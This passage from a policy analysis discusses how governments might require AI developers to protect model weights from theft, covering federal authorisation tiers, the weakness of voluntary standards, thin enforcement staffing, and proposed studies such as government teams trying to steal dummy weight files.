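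Authorisation for federal use would base security requirements on the sensitivity of the government data a model handles. A developer whose model helps with personnel files would need security levels 1 to 3, while one whose model analyses top-secret intelligence would need level 5. The government could introduce this without a new law, but developers could avoid the requirements by giving up federal customers. Industry certification would be even easier to avoid because it would be voluntary. But companies know their own systems well and may choose cheaper protections that work.

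Experience in other industries suggests that strict rules are of limited use without enough people to enforce them. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of investigators for the US health privacy law fell by 30%, to as few as 60 at one point, while complaints and data breaches rose sharply. Cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants went more than ten years without an update, and the government's authority to enforce the whole chemical security programme expired in 2023. An AI regulator would face faster technical change and would have to compete with AI companies for staff, as CAISI already does.

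Voluntary standards have problems too, because companies can ignore them. Some American electricity companies did so for years, until Congress made the industry's reliability standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. AI developers also have a reason to hold back on security if they expect their competitors to spend less on it.

### How strong the evidence is

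Other teams can repeat the experiments on removing safeguards, but the case for particular weight-security rules depends much more on expert judgement. Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 people between January and March 2025, relatively few of whom worked at AI companies at the time. They found too little public data on companies' security to say which of the schemes they studied protected systems best, so their ratings of "high" and "low" are informed predictions. The link between RAND's levels and particular protections is also uncertain, because the report describes the 2024 recommendations as preliminary and says they would only roughly achieve each level.

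The experts have good reasons for much of their advice. For example, if a model's weights take up a terabyte and its servers can send out only a gigabyte a day, a thief needs 1,000 days to copy them over the network. The benefit of this limit is clear without a trial, but an engineer with physical access might carry out a disk, and a strict limit might interfere with normal work. Mitch and colleagues found no formal standards for several protections of this kind, including limits on outgoing data and monitoring of who uses the weights. They recommend pilot experiments with new security hardware before anyone writes standards for it.

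Regulators could also collect confidential reports from every large developer of attempted thefts, whether or not they succeeded. At present, a company that reports no thefts may have excellent security, or it may have failed to notice one. Data from several companies over several years would show which protections attackers got past most often and whether security improved after a new rule took effect.

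The most useful study would test RAND's levels. Developers could place a dummy file of realistic size where they normally keep their weights, and government teams could try to steal it with the skills, money and time of each kind of attacker. If the teams stole the file as easily from companies at level 3 as from those at level 2, a legislature would have little reason to make companies pay for level 3.
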